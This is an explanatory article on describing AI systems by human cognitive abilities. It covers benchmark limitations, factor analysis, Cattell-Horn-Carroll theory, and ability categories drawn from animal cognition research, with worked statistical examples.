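# Cognition-based capability frameworks for AI: describing models by human cognitive abilities

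## What it means to describe an AI system by its cognitive abilities

A cognition-based capability framework describes an AI system by abilities such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge. Developers more often describe their systems by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for marking the answers. Most of the abilities in these frameworks come from psychology, where researchers have measured human minds for more than a century. The three main frameworks date from 2025 and 2026.

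### The trouble with a benchmark score

In early 2025 the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) argues that very little follows from this figure. The average does not help estimate the model's chances of solving a particular problem from the same examination, even when the problem is known to be very easy or very hard, and it is a poor predictor of performance even on other mathematics benchmarks.

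A performance score depends on the questions as much as on the system. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), such a score extrapolates only to datasets with the same mix of domains and the same difficulty within each, and real work seldom has that mix. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use the example of a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict failure at three, but knowing only that the athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts doesn't help the coach predict anything without also knowing how high the bar was.

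### Task, skill and ability

A history question might ask for the year of an undated letter whose writer complains at length about the restored French king and mentions that Napoleon has just left Elba. The answer is 1815. The question tests reading, because the news is in the middle of the complaint; recall, because the letter doesn't give the date of the escape; and inference, because a letter that treats the escape as recent must come from the same year. If a system answers 1821, it gets no mark, and nobody can tell from the score whether it misread the letter, didn't know the date of the escape, or had both pieces of information and failed to connect them.

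Answering this one question is a task. Dating documents from internal evidence is a skill, which people learn, improve with practice and sometimes forget. Reading comprehension, recall and reasoning are abilities, which are more general and let a person acquire that skill and many others. This usage follows Hernández-Orallo's OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*. He groups knowledge with skills, as something people use their abilities to acquire, but the main AI frameworks measure knowledge as well as abilities.

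He argues for looking at abilities because success at one task is poor evidence of success at another. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but took about another twenty years to match people at Go, a board game that looks similar. The chess and Go programs worked in completely different ways.

An ability profile lists a system's results by category. Individual frameworks call the top-level categories domains, faculties or dimensions. Zhou and colleagues give a small example; the ability names are added here. A system has level 1 in planning, 2 in recall, 4 in arithmetic and 2 in vision, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, in the same order. The system will probably fail because its recall is too low. Another system, with levels 2, 4, 1 and 2, has the same average of 2.25 but meets every demand.

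Current AI systems tend to have jagged profiles, with very high results in some categories and very low ones in others. Prunty and colleagues contrast language models' factual knowledge, which vastly exceeds any individual's, with their fragile performance at perceiving and acting in cluttered visual surroundings. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an AI system with expert knowledge also has basic abilities, though an employer can assume that an applicant who knows contract law can find their way around an office.

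### Constructs and construct validity

Researchers infer reasoning ability from performance on tasks because they cannot measure it directly, the way they can measure height. Psychologists call a property inferred this way a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into parts to show where validity can fail. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A model can score well by recalling problems that appeared in its training data, or score badly despite reasoning correctly because its answer is in the wrong format. In tests of commonsense reasoning, knowledge and reasoning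 are hard to separate.

Twenty-nine experts working with Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

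One way to check whether benchmarks measure the same ability is to see how their scores correlate across models. If two mathematics benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that the two should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a history trivia quiz. If all benchmarks correlated equally with one another, the scores would be evidence only of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of mathematical reasoning in particular.

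### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis applies this reasoning to many tests at once, explaining the correlations among their scores with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Suppose a few hundred people take four tests, and their scores correlate as shown below (the numbers are invented). A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests fall exactly on an upward-sloping straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

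| | Vocabulary | History facts | Number series | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| History facts | 0.72 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Number series | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 1 |

Vocabulary scores correlate with history facts scores (0.72), and number series scores with shape puzzle scores (0.54), while the four correlations across those groups are weak. This pattern suggests two factors, A and B. Factor analysis models the scores as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one person's scores, f is that person's standing on the factors, and e is the part of each score specific to that test, including luck. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor.

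The loadings that exactly reproduce the correlations in this table are 0.9 for vocabulary and 0.8 for history facts on A, and 0.9 for number series and 0.6 for shape puzzles on B, with a correlation of one third between A and B. The correlation between two tests of the same factor is the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and history facts give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For tests of different factors, one also multiplies by the correlation between A and B, so vocabulary and number series give 0.9 × 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.27. Because A and B are correlated, an analyst can suppose one further factor behind both. In human data, that is the general factor, or g. Kyllonen writes in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, another of the OECD's chapters, that positive correlations between any two cognitive tests are a universal finding in research on human abilities.

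The analysis produces factors A and B, but researchers must name them. A might be verbal ability, general knowledge or years of schooling. B might be reasoning or a liking for puzzles. The numbers fit all of these equally well, so researchers have to judge what the tests with high loadings have in common. The name they choose can fit some of those tests poorly. Kearns describes a 2023 analysis of 29 language models in which Ryan Burnell and three co-authors labelled one factor "Comprehension", although it also loaded on tests of factual knowledge and deductive reasoning. Researchers can instead use a confirmatory analysis, in which they decide beforehand which tests belong to which factor and check whether the data fit, whereas an exploratory analysis leaves all the loadings open.

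The factors also depend on which tests are included. Factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it", as the intelligence researcher Wendy Johnson put it in a remark quoted by Kyllonen. Without the number series and shape puzzles, B would disappear from the table, even though the people tested were the same. The factors depend just as much on who takes the tests. The ADeLe Team, the group behind one of the main frameworks, points out that an ability which everyone in a population has, or everyone lacks, explains none of the differences between them and so yields no factor. Everyone in the example could see the page and follow the instructions, so neither ability appears as a factor.

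A list of the ways in which people differ leaves out the abilities they share. This does little harm when testing human adults, because examiners can assume those abilities without testing them. Elliott explains in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* that every test samples some abilities and relies on assumptions about the rest, and that assumptions that hold for people may not hold for machines. The list might therefore omit an ability that an AI system lacks.

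### Abilities, tasks and economic output

Evaluators can describe a system by its abilities, by the tasks it completes or by the economic value of its work. Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2016) recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. It makes sense to test a delivery firm's route-planning program by having it plan routes, but a general-purpose model has no such defining task.

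Task-based tests are still necessary. Anyone about to deploy a system in a particular workflow has to test it on that workflow, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that their cognitive tests are no substitute. The reason, according to Elliott, is that a system can fail at a task even when each ability is strong enough, if the abilities do not work together. Tests of separate abilities can find a weak one, but only testing the whole task will expose a failure to combine them.

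Economic descriptions serve people who want to know how AI will affect jobs and production. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately define it by the abilities of a well-educated adult instead, and warn that their AGI score does not directly predict automation.

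An ability profile can still help answer economic questions. Some researchers estimate which occupations AI will affect by sorting records of chatbot use into standard lists of job tasks. Prunty and colleagues object that this method covers only the tasks people already give to current systems and becomes outdated with every new release, whereas the mental demands of a job change slowly. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much various abilities mattered in their work, and matched the answers to profiles of six AI systems. Because the employees rated relative importance, the match cannot establish that a system is good enough for a job, and Prunty and colleagues propose using it to choose what to pilot.

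### Uses in safety and governance

People concerned with safety want profiles mainly to anticipate failures on untested tasks. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures follow a known pattern is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails at random. Staff can take over where the weaker system is likely to fail, but with the more accurate one they must check everything or accept a risk they cannot estimate. The same reasoning applies to oversight. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), information about abilities is relevant to how a system will behave outside controlled conditions "or when things go wrong".

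All this assumes that ability profiles predict performance. Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 language models and 63 tasks. Using ratings of what each item demanded, they predicted success on individual items better than competing methods did, with the clearest advantage on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The ADeLe Team notes that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

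Even an accurate profile of a system's abilities covers only part of what a safety evaluator needs to know. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do. Propensities include how willing it is to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values. Two systems with the same abilities could differ greatly in these propensities.

Regulators can also use profiles to state what legal thresholds mean. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of any "general-purpose AI model", which it defines partly by "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". An explanatory passage in the Act gives a rule of thumb that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on a large amount of data, should count. Parameters are easy to count, but they measure a model's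 size rather than the range of tasks it can perform.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring generality itself. The method scores a model in four cognitive domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning, compares the results with human performance, and combines them into one measure. A regulator who set a threshold on that measure could say what a model above it can do. Burden and colleagues, who do not speak for the Commission, leave the choice of threshold to the authorities and show that moving it changes how models are classified.

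The Act also has a stricter tier for models with "high impact capabilities". For this tier, a companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a weighted score over several benchmarks, with a threshold taken from a reference model. This method is simpler to run, but its result is relative. A model that passes is about as strong overall as the reference model, and the total score doesn't show which abilities it is strong in.

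### Where the categories come from

The categories come mainly from two sources: a century of research testing how people differ, and comparative cognition, the study of similarities and differences in cognitive abilities across animal species, including humans. In the first, researchers used factor analysis of test results to identify groups of related abilities. In comparative cognition, researchers cannot assume that their subjects understand instructions or had a human upbringing, so they have had to test directly for abilities that people who test humans take for granted.

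Three frameworks turn such categories into measurements. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system from 0 to 100% across ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, from one general ability down to many narrow ones. Burnell and colleagues, in work at Google DeepMind, propose ten faculties and suggest placing a system's performance on each within the range of scores from a sample of adults. Zhou and colleagues, whose ADeLe method appeared in *Nature* in 2026, draw on animal research as well as human psychology. They rate how much a test item demands of each of 18 dimensions and infer a system's level from the demand at which it starts to fail.

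## Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and the case for using it

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is the most widely recognised classification of human cognitive abilities. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it. A century of testing supports the theory, but psychologists still disagree about how many separate abilities the tests can distinguish and whether a general ability lies behind them.

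### From one factor to many

In 1904 Charles Spearman analysed scores on school-like tests and found that people who did well on one tended to do well on the others. He concluded that every test draws on a general factor, g, and on something specific to that test. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports that Spearman took g to be a capacity to see relations and deduce new information from them, and speculated that it came from a kind of "mental energy" in the brain.

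Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to a larger group of college students and in 1938 reported a different result, with seven factors: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. The two men could both be right, because if Thurstone's factors correlate with one another, a further factor can account for those correlations, just as one could account for the correlation between A and B in the four-test example. The number of tests kept growing, and during the Second World War a unit of the US Army Air Force tried to develop a test for every mental function its psychologists could think of, including foresight and planning.

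Cattell, whose mentor was Spearman, divided general ability into fluid ability, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is what a person has learned from schooling and culture. People who have a lot of one usually have a lot of the other, but Kyllonen notes that fluid ability peaks at an earlier age. Cattell and Horn published a joint account of the distinction in 1966, and Horn later extended the list to eight broad abilities, with about 80 narrower ones beneath them.

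By the 1980s psychologists had published hundreds of such studies, each with its own tests, participants and names for factors. Carroll collected about 460 datasets from almost a century of research and reanalysed them all with one statistical procedure. He compared the content of the tests to decide which factors from different studies were the same, which Kyllonen describes as informed but subjective judgement. Carroll's book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) arranged the results in three layers, which he called strata, with g at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle, and between four and fourteen narrow abilities under each broad one. Horn compared the book to Mendeleev's periodic table.

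Carroll's middle layer looked much like Horn's list, which was convenient for test designers. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) describes how Richard Woodcock, co-author of the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests, got Horn and Carroll to accept the joint label Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) in 1999. One publisher was then developing two test batteries with overlapping staff, who needed a common name for the model behind them. McGrew and Woodcock published the first formal definition of CHC theory in a test manual in 2001. McGrew, who worked with both theorists for many years, calls the union an "arranged marriage". He reports that both men came to dislike the label because it implied an agreement they had never reached, and he now prefers the plural "CHC theories".

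### The three layers

According to *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the theory places g above 17 broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones. The table below defines ten broad abilities and gives sample tasks from the fifth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson tests, which the publisher's *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) describes.

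| Broad ability | Definition | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving new problems without relying on learned methods | Work out the rule in a grid of figures and choose the figure that completes it |
| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Understanding and using the knowledge of one's culture | Give a word that means the same as another word, or the opposite |
| Short-term working memory (Gwm) | Holding information in mind while working with it | Hear a mixed list of animals and digits, then name the animal that came before a certain digit |
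| Long-term storage (Gl) | Storing new information in long-term memory | Listen to a short story and retell it in detail |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Bringing stored information to mind quickly and accurately | Name as many members of a category as possible in one minute |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Using mental images to solve problems | Find the two block figures, out of five, that are rotated copies of another |
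| Auditory processing (Ga) | Distinguishing, remembering and working with sounds | Hear the separate sounds of a word and say the whole word |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing simple tasks quickly and accurately | Tap the two identical numbers in each row of six, for three minutes |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Basic and advanced literacy | Write down dictated sentences with correct spelling and punctuation |
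| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematical knowledge and skill | Solve written calculation problems |

The number of abilities varies by author. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* (2021) also gives 17 broad abilities, but treats three, including touch, as unconfirmed. It adds that leading CHC researchers see support for perhaps 20. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) gives about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The longer lists include smell, touch and bodily movement, which Carroll considered outside the range of cognitive abilities.

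Each narrow ability corresponds closely to a type of test. Under fluid reasoning, Carroll placed induction, deduction (which he called general sequential reasoning), quantitative reasoning and speed of reasoning. Visualisation is a narrow ability under visual processing. In one test of visual processing, by the psychologist J. P. Guilford, people imagine painting a wooden block red and cutting it into 27 equal cubes, then count the cubes with exactly one red side. The answer is six, one from the middle of each face.

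Researchers and publishers keep revising the list of broad abilities. They treated storage and retrieval as a single ability until evidence accumulated that learning something and recalling it quickly were distinct. The 2025 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson no longer has auditory tests in its main cognitive battery. LaForte and colleagues explain that auditory processing was among the least robust of Carroll's broad abilities, and that users had complained about how it affected the total scores of people who were weak in it.

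### The case for using it on AI

Kyllonen compared CHC theory with other taxonomies for an OECD project on measuring the capabilities of AI. He wanted a comprehensive list of abilities with little overlap and with tests clearly connected to each ability. The closest rival, g-VPR, puts verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities directly below g. It has fitted a few datasets slightly better than CHC theory, but Kyllonen thought this was too little to justify a switch.

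The other candidates were less suitable. Research on executive function covers only working memory, inhibitory control and mental flexibility, and CHC theory can accommodate its tests. Cognitive architectures, computer simulations of human problem solving, specify mental processes more precisely, but researchers usually test them with simple laboratory tasks that serve narrow purposes. AI textbooks divide their subject into topics such as planning, learning and perception, but Kyllonen found the AI literature too large and varied to characterise its tests.

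CHC theory has far more evidence behind it than a list an evaluator might draw up from scratch. Niileksela and colleagues collected 47,231 correlations between tests from the manuals of 122 published batteries. For each of the eight cognitive abilities they examined, tests of that ability correlated more strongly with one another, on average, than with tests of any other ability. This is some evidence that CHC groups the tests correctly. But they used only tests that specialists had already judged to be good measures of one ability, leaving out tests such as repeating a nonsense word, which requires both auditory processing and working memory.

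All this evidence comes from people. Kyllonen reasons that two highly correlated tasks should share skills, so training on one should help with the other. An evaluator who applies the same categories to AI assumes that the tasks also share skills in AI systems, which only scores from those systems can confirm.

The layers allow both a summary and a detailed reading of the same data. Niileksela and colleagues analyzed their data on school mathematics at all three layers. In their model, a person one standard deviation higher on g scores about 0.62 standard deviations higher on tests of mathematical knowledge. Among the broad abilities, fluid reasoning and comprehension-knowledge had the largest effects on those tests. In a follow-up analysis of narrow abilities, vocabulary and induction had some of the largest effects. For an AI system, a regulator might need only the summary, while a developer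 could use the detail to decide what to improve.

Evaluators also need tests, and many already exist for CHC abilities. Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, offers researchers a kit of tests for 46 factors, free or for a small charge, and the open-source International Cognitive Ability Resource covers 19 domains. Commercial batteries include human results for comparison. For example, the norms for the fifth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson come from 5,837 people aged 3 to over 90.

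Some of these tests make little sense for machines. Processing speed tests typically time people on easy vocabulary or reasoning questions, and Kyllonen expects a computer's time on them to add little information. Other tests rely on correlations between human abilities that may not hold in machines. For example, a vocabulary test is a useful indicator of verbal ability in people because those who know many words usually also understand paragraphs well.

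A shared vocabulary makes results easier to compare. McGrew quotes the hope that CHC theory would provide "a common framework and nomenclature" for researchers who disagree about particular constructs. Evaluators could also compare a system's results with the demands of a job, because the US Department of Labor publishes ratings of how much 52 abilities matter in more than 950 occupations, and the cognitive abilities on its list largely match CHC theory. Psychologists also have names for common faults in tests. Construct underrepresentation, for example, occurs when a test covers only part of an ability, such as when a test of verbal ability measures only vocabulary.

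Kyllonen recommended the middle layer for testing AI and suggested adding emotional intelligence and the ability to collaborate and communicate. One item on emotions asks whether a man who has always been able to work out new appliances, but cannot get his new phone to function, is most likely to feel distressed, confused, surprised, relieved or frustrated. Kyllonen gave low priority to speed, movement and the senses. He also doubted that memory tests would be useful, because working memory overlaps so much with fluid reasoning and because technology reduces the need to memorise arbitrary strings. Hendrycks and colleagues later kept memory, hearing and speed in their AGI score, so evaluators who adopt CHC theory must still decide which of its abilities matter for AI.

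### Horn and Carroll on the general factor

Because cognitive tests correlate positively, an analyst can always extract a large general factor, called g, from them. Horn denied that g was an ability and regarded it as a statistical abstraction that corresponded to nothing in the brain. Carroll thought g might reflect a biological property that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information. Cattell took a middle position and replaced the single g with several general capacities, including fluid reasoning, memory and speed.

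Carroll returned to the question in May 2003, a few weeks before he died. He and McGrew analysed scores on 46 tests from 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 and found a large general factor. In a follow-up analysis that McGrew completed in 2022, 35 of the 46 tests had loadings of at least 0.5 on that factor. McGrew concludes that the results support Carroll's model over Horn's.

A large general factor does not prove that a general ability causes the scores, and Carroll allowed that g might be a "mathematical artifact". LaForte and colleagues describe three structural models of the current Woodcock-Johnson tests as equally plausible. The tests' publisher, Riverside Insights (2025), used a model with ten correlated broad abilities and no g to check whether the tests work the same way across groups that differ in race or ethnicity, gender and age. The tests belonged to the same factors, with equivalent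 loadings, across these groups.

Psychologists also disagree about how close fluid reasoning is to g. Kyllonen describes the two as identical or nearly so, in which case a good reasoning test would come close to measuring general ability. In McGrew's analysis, however, fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.83 on g, below comprehension-knowledge at 0.89 and reading and writing at 0.88. By these figures, reasoning represents general ability no better than those two abilities do, and an evaluator who tests only reasoning will miss much of general ability.

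### Correlations without a general ability

Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, explains g without assuming a single underlying ability. In this account, each test draws on several mental processes, and two tests correlate because they share some of those processes.

A simple example shows how such overlap can produce a general factor. Suppose people differ equally in three unrelated processes, P, Q and R, and their scores on three tests equal P + Q, Q + R and P + R. Any two tests share one process, so every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A factor analyst with only the scores could explain these correlations perfectly with one general factor, on which each test has a loading of about 0.71 (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5), even though no process contributes to all three tests and nobody in the example has a general ability.

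Kovács and Conway give working memory and the control of attention a central role because many different tests require them. McGrew and colleagues compare g in such theories to the horsepower of a car. Horsepower is a useful measure of what the fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems achieve together, but it is not a part of the engine.

When two tests fell on different factors, Carroll took this as a sign that they involved different processes, but he was much more reluctant to infer a shared process from a correlation between tests. Whether to expect a general factor in machines depends partly on what causes g, the general factor in human test scores. If g comes from a property of the human brain, a machine need not have anything like it, but if g comes from overlap between the processes that tests require, a general factor could appear in any group of systems that reuse the same processes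 across tests.

### How many abilities the tests support

In a 2019 article published with several other critiques that Kyllonen summarises, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argue that the tests support fewer factors than CHC theory names. Canivez and his collaborators think that examiners can measure g reliably, but that scores for broad abilities are unreliable in individuals and add very little information to the total score. According to Kyllonen's own survey, g accounts for 30% to 70% of the differences between people on any test.

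The size of a broad ability's contribution depends on how the analyst divides the credit. McGrew's loading for fluid reasoning on g is 0.83. Squaring a loading gives the share of differences it explains, so if a puzzle test has a loading of 0.8 on fluid reasoning, fluid reasoning explains 64% of the differences in puzzle scores. But g in turn explains 69% of the differences in fluid reasoning, so an analyst who credits g first assigns 44% of the differences in puzzle scores to g and only 20% to fluid reasoning. Defenders and critics of the broad abilities can therefore cite different figures from the same data.

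The critics have a stronger case about individual profiles. When an examiner subtracts one score from another, whatever the two have in common cancels out, but the measurement error in both remains. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 10% of the variation in their scores is error, and their scores vary equally and correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the difference is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so half of the variation in the differences is error. Scores in different school subjects in PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, correlate at 0.8 or higher. With a correlation of 0.3, the reliability of the difference would be 0.86. A profile is therefore much more trustworthy in a population whose abilities vary independently.

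Critics also consider the evidence circular. Publishers used the theory to design the Woodcock-Johnson tests, and researchers then cited results from those tests in support of the theory. McGrew, a co-author of the tests, accepts the gist of this objection for the early years but calls it moot today, because the theory now belongs to a much wider community of researchers. He cites a study of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 participants, that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests.

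McGrew and colleagues offer another reply, using a method that does not assume g. Using the scores of 3,258 people aged 9 to 19 on 20 tests, they measured how strongly each pair of tests was related after allowing for the other 18. The tests formed groups that matched seven CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, working memory, retrieval fluency, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. Stefan Dombrowski and co-authors had failed to find all seven in similar samples, which McGrew and colleagues attribute mainly to the Dombrowski team's use of methods centred on g. However, McGrew and colleagues had chosen their 20 tests beforehand as the purest measures of CHC abilities, which made the groups easier to find.

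Their analysis also showed that one Woodcock-Johnson test had been misclassified. Number Series, in which people supply the missing number in a sequence, had been a main measure of fluid reasoning. When McGrew and colleagues added it to the network with two mathematics tests, it was much more closely related to the mathematics tests than to the reasoning tests. The 2025 edition instead uses a test with grids of figures as its primary measure of fluid reasoning.

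Kyllonen reports the criticism that CHC theory draws the boundaries between abilities poorly by grouping recalling knowledge with producing new ideas, although only the latter is creative. Separating storage from retrieval has not resolved this, because producing ideas is still classed under retrieval fluency. An AI system could recall facts very well but produce few new ideas, and a single retrieval score would hide the difference.

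Kyllonen nevertheless considers the theory comprehensive and transparent enough to serve as a taxonomy. The studies its defenders cite support roughly seven to ten broad abilities, enough for a useful profile but well short of 17.

### Abilities that people share

As the ADeLe Team pointed out, an ability that everyone shares yields no factor. The arithmetic behind this is short.

Suppose that two tests both depend on understanding the instructions, U. The first also depends on an ability A, and the second on an ability B. Each score is the sum of U and the other ability, and U, A and B are unrelated to one another. Let A and B each have a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely people spread around the average. The correlation between the tests is then:

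r = Var(U) / (Var(U) + 1)

In a group of small children, understanding might vary as much as A and B do. Var(U) is then 1 and the correlation is 0.5, a clear sign that the two tests have something in common. Among adults, nearly all of whom understand the instructions, Var(U) might be 0.05, and the correlation falls to about 0.05. If everyone understands the instructions equally well, the correlation is zero and an analyst finds no common factor, even though the tests require understanding as much as before.

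Niileksela and colleagues accounted for this effect by excluding clinical samples, because a narrower or wider range of ability in such groups can change the size of the correlations. Test developers also have little use for items that every adult gets right, since those items do not distinguish between people. Abilities that adults share therefore tend to be left out of the tests before anyone analyses the scores.

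Guilford's painted block shows how this can mislead someone testing a machine. To count the cubes, a person has to know that the paint stays on the outside, that cutting exposes bare wood and that none of the cubes vanish. All adults know this, so differences in their scores mostly reflect how well they can picture the block. That makes it reasonable to classify the item under visual processing. A machine might represent the shape perfectly and still fail because it lacks knowledge of how solid objects behave. CHC theory has no broad ability for that, so an evaluator following it would record a weakness in visual processing.

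*How do we measure attention?* (2021) points out that CHC theory has no broad ability for attention, even though people differ in it. The theory treats attention as a property of many mental systems and mentions it under fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. An evaluator who wants a separate score for attention has to define it on some basis other than CHC theory.

Testing more adults would not reveal the shared abilities, because those adults would have them too. Researchers can find some of these abilities by studying groups in which the abilities vary, such as very young children or people with brain injuries. They have to find the rest by working out what each task requires, whether or not anyone fails it.

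## Categories taken from the study of animal minds

Comparative cognition has given AI evaluators categories that CHC theory lacks, along with methods for testing subjects very unlike human adults. Researchers cannot give a crow written instructions, for example, so they have to infer its abilities from its behaviour. The categories reached the ADeLe scales through a list of fourteen abilities that José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold published in 2019.

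### Tests without words

A test without words needs a situation in which subjects that have an ability will act differently from those that lack it. To test for object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists, the psychologist Jean Piaget covered a toy with a cloth and watched whether infants looked for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes how researchers studied memory in western scrub jays, which hide food in many places. The birds remember what they hid, where and when, and they don't go back for worms that have had time to spoil.

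In a detour task, which tests navigation, an animal sees food behind a barrier and has to move away from the food to get around the barrier. Researchers test self-control by offering a small reward now or a larger one later. They test sense of number by letting an animal choose between two groups of items, with the items sized so that the group with more items does not always cover more area. To test causal understanding, they might change how an apparatus works and check whether the animal adjusts. To find out whether chimpanzees take account of what others can see, researchers have watched whether a low-ranking chimpanzee goes for food that a dominant rival cannot see. To test metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge, they may let an animal skip a hard trial for a small but certain reward. If the animal does better on trials it chooses to take than on trials it cannot skip,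 it probably has some information about its own chances of success.

Intelligence tests for adults cover few of the abilities studied in animals. They omit object permanence and a basic grasp of cause and effect because practically all adults have them. They do cover number, but they start with written arithmetic rather than with telling a group of five things from a group of eight.

Adults clearly differ in navigation, self-control, metacognition and understanding other minds, so the same explanation doesn't work for these abilities. The format of the tests explains more. A test taken at a table doesn't show whether someone can find their way back to a place, and marking answers only right or wrong gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer the person was sure of. Psychologists do study self-control, but mostly as part of executive function or personality.

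### Fourteen abilities from six lists

According to Hernández-Orallo, a list of abilities based on human populations can mislead people who test machines in two ways. It can group very different abilities because they happen to go together in humans, and it can separate similar abilities because different genes or parts of the brain handle them. The divisions of AI research are not an obvious replacement, since they follow current techniques.

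Hernández-Orallo and Vold drew up their list in *AI Extenders* (2019) to find out which human abilities AI tools could extend, as a notebook extends memory. They were not trying to evaluate AI systems. They found no standard catalogue of abilities, so they merged several existing ones.

*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) describes the merger in more detail. Two of the six lists, Thurstone's primary abilities and the broad abilities of CHC theory, came from human testing. One was the table of contents of a 2006 handbook of comparative cognition, edited by Edward Wasserman and Thomas Zentall. The other three came from AI: the main areas covered by the *AI Journal*, a list of competencies for AGI, and the events of the I-athlon, a proposed contest to test machines on many abilities.

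Hernández-Orallo and Vold combined synonyms and related terms. They kept two abilities separate if a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. They dropped smell and processing speed, the latter because they did not consider it a proper ability. The list also leaves out specific skills such as driving and very general traits such as creativity. It excludes personality too, which Tolan and colleagues think developers can simulate by changing a machine's goals.

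The table below lists the fourteen abilities. Hernández-Orallo and Vold name their source lists but do not say which one each ability came from, so the last two columns show the closest headings in the human lists and in the handbook. The handbook's ten section titles appear on the website of the bookseller NHBS.

| Ability | What it covers | Closest human heading | Closest animal heading |
|---|---|---|---|
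| Memory processes | Storing information and recovering it later | Short-term memory; long-term storage and retrieval | Memory processes |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Perceiving things and handling them with limbs or other actuators | None | Tool fabrication and use |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects, symbols and movement in images | Visual processing | Perception and illusion |
| Auditory processing | Processing speech, music and other sound, even in noise | Auditory processing | Perception and illusion |
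| Attention and search | Focusing on what is relevant and finding what meets a criterion | None | Attention and search |
| Planning, decision-making and acting | Anticipating consequences and choosing a course of action | None | Problem solving and behavioural flexibility |
| Comprehension and expression | Understanding language and other representations, and expressing ideas | Reading and writing; verbal comprehension | None |
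| Communication | Exchanging information with others to achieve a given effect | None | None |
| Emotion and self-control | Understanding others' emotions, and recognising and controlling one's own | None | None |
| Navigation | Moving oneself or objects safely from place to place | None | Spatial cognition |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples, instructions and demonstrations | Fluid intelligence | Conceptualisation and categorisation; pattern learning |
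| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Inferring new information from quantities or logical relations | Quantitative reasoning; Thurstone's reasoning | Timing and counting |
| Mind modelling and social interaction | Working out what others believe, want and intend | None | Social cognition processes |
| Metacognition | Judging one's own abilities and chances of success | None | None |

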